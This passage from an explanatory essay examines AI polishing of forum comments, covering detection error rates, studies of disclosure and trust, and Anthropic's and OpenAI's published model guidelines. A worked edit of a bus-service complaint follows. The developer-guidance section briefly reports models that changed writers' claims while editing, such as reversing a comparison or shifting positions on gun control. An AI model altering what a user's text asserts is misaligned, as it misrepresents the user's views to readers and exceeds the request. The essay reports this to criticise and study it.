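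Those results are for whole articles or passages written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. A forum also has to judge short comments and comments that mix the two, as polished ones do. A strict threshold would have missed at least a quarter of the edited complaints in Shin and colleagues' test. Researchers at Pangram have since built a program that estimates how heavily AI edited a text, which might let a site permit light correction and act only on heavier editing.

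Even a very good detector produces some false accusations. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 comments are AI-generated, and that the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It flags 450 comments correctly and about 48 incorrectly, so roughly one accusation in ten is false. If the errors fall mostly on people whose English is plain or whose style is unusual, as autistic writers have reported, those people face a higher risk of false accusation than the average rate suggests.

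Wikipedia's guideline tells editors not to act on style alone, because some people may write like a model. According to heise online, editors should check whether the text complies with the site's content policies and look at the author's recent changes. An encyclopedia can do this because every claim is supposed to have a source. This is harder on a forum, where the only source for a claim about the quarry road may be the person who walks along it.

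### What disclosure does to trust

A site that can't detect polishing reliably may ask writers to disclose it, but honest writers then lose readers' trust. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in 2025 in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. In one, admitting to grading with AI lowered students' trust in a professor by about 16%. Changing the wording of the admission did not remove the effect. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI, so admitting it is still the safer course for a writer who expects to be caught.

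Part of the loss of trust may come from readers misunderstanding what an AI label means. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people think it less accurate and made them less willing to share it, even when it was true or a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Readers assumed that AI had done everything, without human supervision. On a forum, a general AI label would therefore mislead readers about someone who had only asked for help with verbs. "I wrote this myself and a program corrected my English" would be more informative, although nobody seems to have tested whether it reduces trust less.

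A writer who loses readers' trust may still persuade them. In a 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as paying college athletes. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing. Most people believed the label, but the message moved opinions by about the same amount in each group, nearly 10 points on average. A reader can weigh a general argument about athletes' pay without knowing who wrote it. The passenger's comment depends more on trust, because the reader has to believe that the shift ends at 9.30 and that the council made a promise.

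Disclosure also goes wrong in practice. At one forum that relied on writers' statements until July 2026, some people who had not used AI for writing added needless disclosures, while authors of low-effort generated posts claimed to have edited them substantially. The moderators switched to automatic labels based on Pangram's score, which they had found remarkably accurate. That solves the problem of false statements, but readers can't tell from a score whether the argument was the author's own.

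### What developers ask of their models

Forum rules put the burden on writers, who often can't see what a model has changed. The model's developer is better placed to prevent the change. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, is Anthropic's main statement of how Claude should behave and is used in training the model. It says a model should read a request "neither too literally nor too liberally", and it applies this to polishing. A model asked to improve an essay's flow has read the request too liberally if it also changes what the essay claims. By that standard, the polished bus comment and the grammar edit in which Claude Haiku reversed the student's comparison both fail.

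In the constitution's example about computer code, if Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. Similarly, when helping a student with an argument, Claude should tell the student that a claim looks weak and leave the claim alone. Claude should also ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and respect a user's decision even when it disagrees.

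The passages on honesty require Claude to express no more confidence than it has and to avoid creating false impressions, but they cover only Claude's own sincere statements. A persuasive essay written at a user's request is a performance, so Claude isn't lying when the essay takes a side. Nor would Claude be lying if it turned the passenger's "maybe" into a demand, since the claim is the passenger's. Instead, the passage on helpfulness protects the passenger from that change. The reader at the council is a third party, and only the more general rules about harm cover the misleading impression that reader gets.

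Under the constitution, Claude should by default keep its own opinions on political topics such as abortion to itself. The constitution also includes the concern that a model talking to so many people could push them towards its views or make everyone's views more alike. Both concerns apply to rewriting, because a model can express an opinion by changing the one in somebody else's text. The tests of social media posts suggest that developers would have to check a model's edits separately from its stated opinions.

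OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), tells the assistant to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and never to pursue goals that the instruction doesn't state or imply. If the intent is unclear, the assistant should make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions and ask where appropriate. The Spec mentions the case of a user who may have left out a "not", and tells the assistant to confirm before doing anything costly. It also asks models not to avoid subjects if doing so in very many conversations would push some opinions out of public debate. That passage is about refusing, but an editing button could have the same result if it reversed the positions in posts mostly in one direction, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did with gun control.

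OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026. The new version has five core values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Transparency includes being truthful about what the model does, which for a model editing text would mean saying what it changed. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The update also drops much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgement for situations their instructions don't cover.

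Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compares the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He considers them similar in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in hard cases. Hard cases are common in polishing: a writer who asks for a "stronger" letter may want firmer verbs or a firmer demand, and being faithful to the writer's intent doesn't settle which.

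Both companies admit that their models may fall short of their published standards. Askell and Carlsmith write in their preface that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target. Developers could measure the gap by having people count how often a model's edits change a claim, and publish the figure with each new model. So far, the target has also proved hard to reach by prompting, as an instruction not to exaggerate barely helped the British writers.

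### A careful edit of the bus comment

If the passenger asks a model to correct the comment, a careful one would return something like this, with the words it added, changed or moved in bold.

> They want **to** stop the 14 bus after 7 in **the** evening and I am against **it**. My shift in the hospital **finishes at** 9.30, so how **do** I go home? It is 4 km and **there is** no light on the road by the quarry. Last winter they **already** cut the Sunday bus. They said **it was** only for some months, but it never came back. If it is the money, then maybe a smaller bus, I don't know. But not nothing.

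Apart from punctuation and capital letters, the edit changes only 11 words, in eight places. It keeps the broken promise, the quarry and the doubt about the remedy. "How do I go home" is clear but a little unusual, so the model could offer the more natural "how do I get home" as an option. Marking the changes matters as much as limiting them, because the passenger can check eight places quickly but would have to read a fresh paragraph from the beginning against the original. Ordinary software can mark the changes by comparing the two texts, so the writer doesn't have to rely on the model's account of them.

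The model should then ask about anything it can't settle from the text, in the passenger's first language if that is easier. "But not nothing" might mean that any bus after 9.30 would do, or that the passenger wants some service all evening, and the council could act on either. The model should also ask about "they", because a comment addressed to the council should perhaps say "you". Two questions are probably enough. The 2025 Model Spec warns, in a passage about models that act on a user's behalf, that asking people to confirm trivial things can train them to say yes to everything. A passenger who is asked about every comma will also soon stop reading the questions.

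The model can also mention what it has left alone. It might suggest that the passenger add the date of the council's promise, if they remember it, or attach the notice. As with the bank complaints, such evidence may help more than any change of wording. The passenger decides whether to follow the suggestion, and the model doesn't invent a date.

A light correction may work less well than a fuller edit. The complaint experiments didn't include a version with only the grammar corrected, so nobody knows how much of the gain from ChatGPT's fuller edits it would have kept. An official who dismisses informal letters may dismiss this one. If the passenger wants a formal letter, the model should write it, keep the Sunday promise, leave out the "essential workers", and tell the passenger which sentences are now firmer than the original.

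The marked version would count as a basic copyedit under English Wikipedia's rule for articles. On Hacker News it would still be an AI-edited comment, so the passenger would have to post the original.
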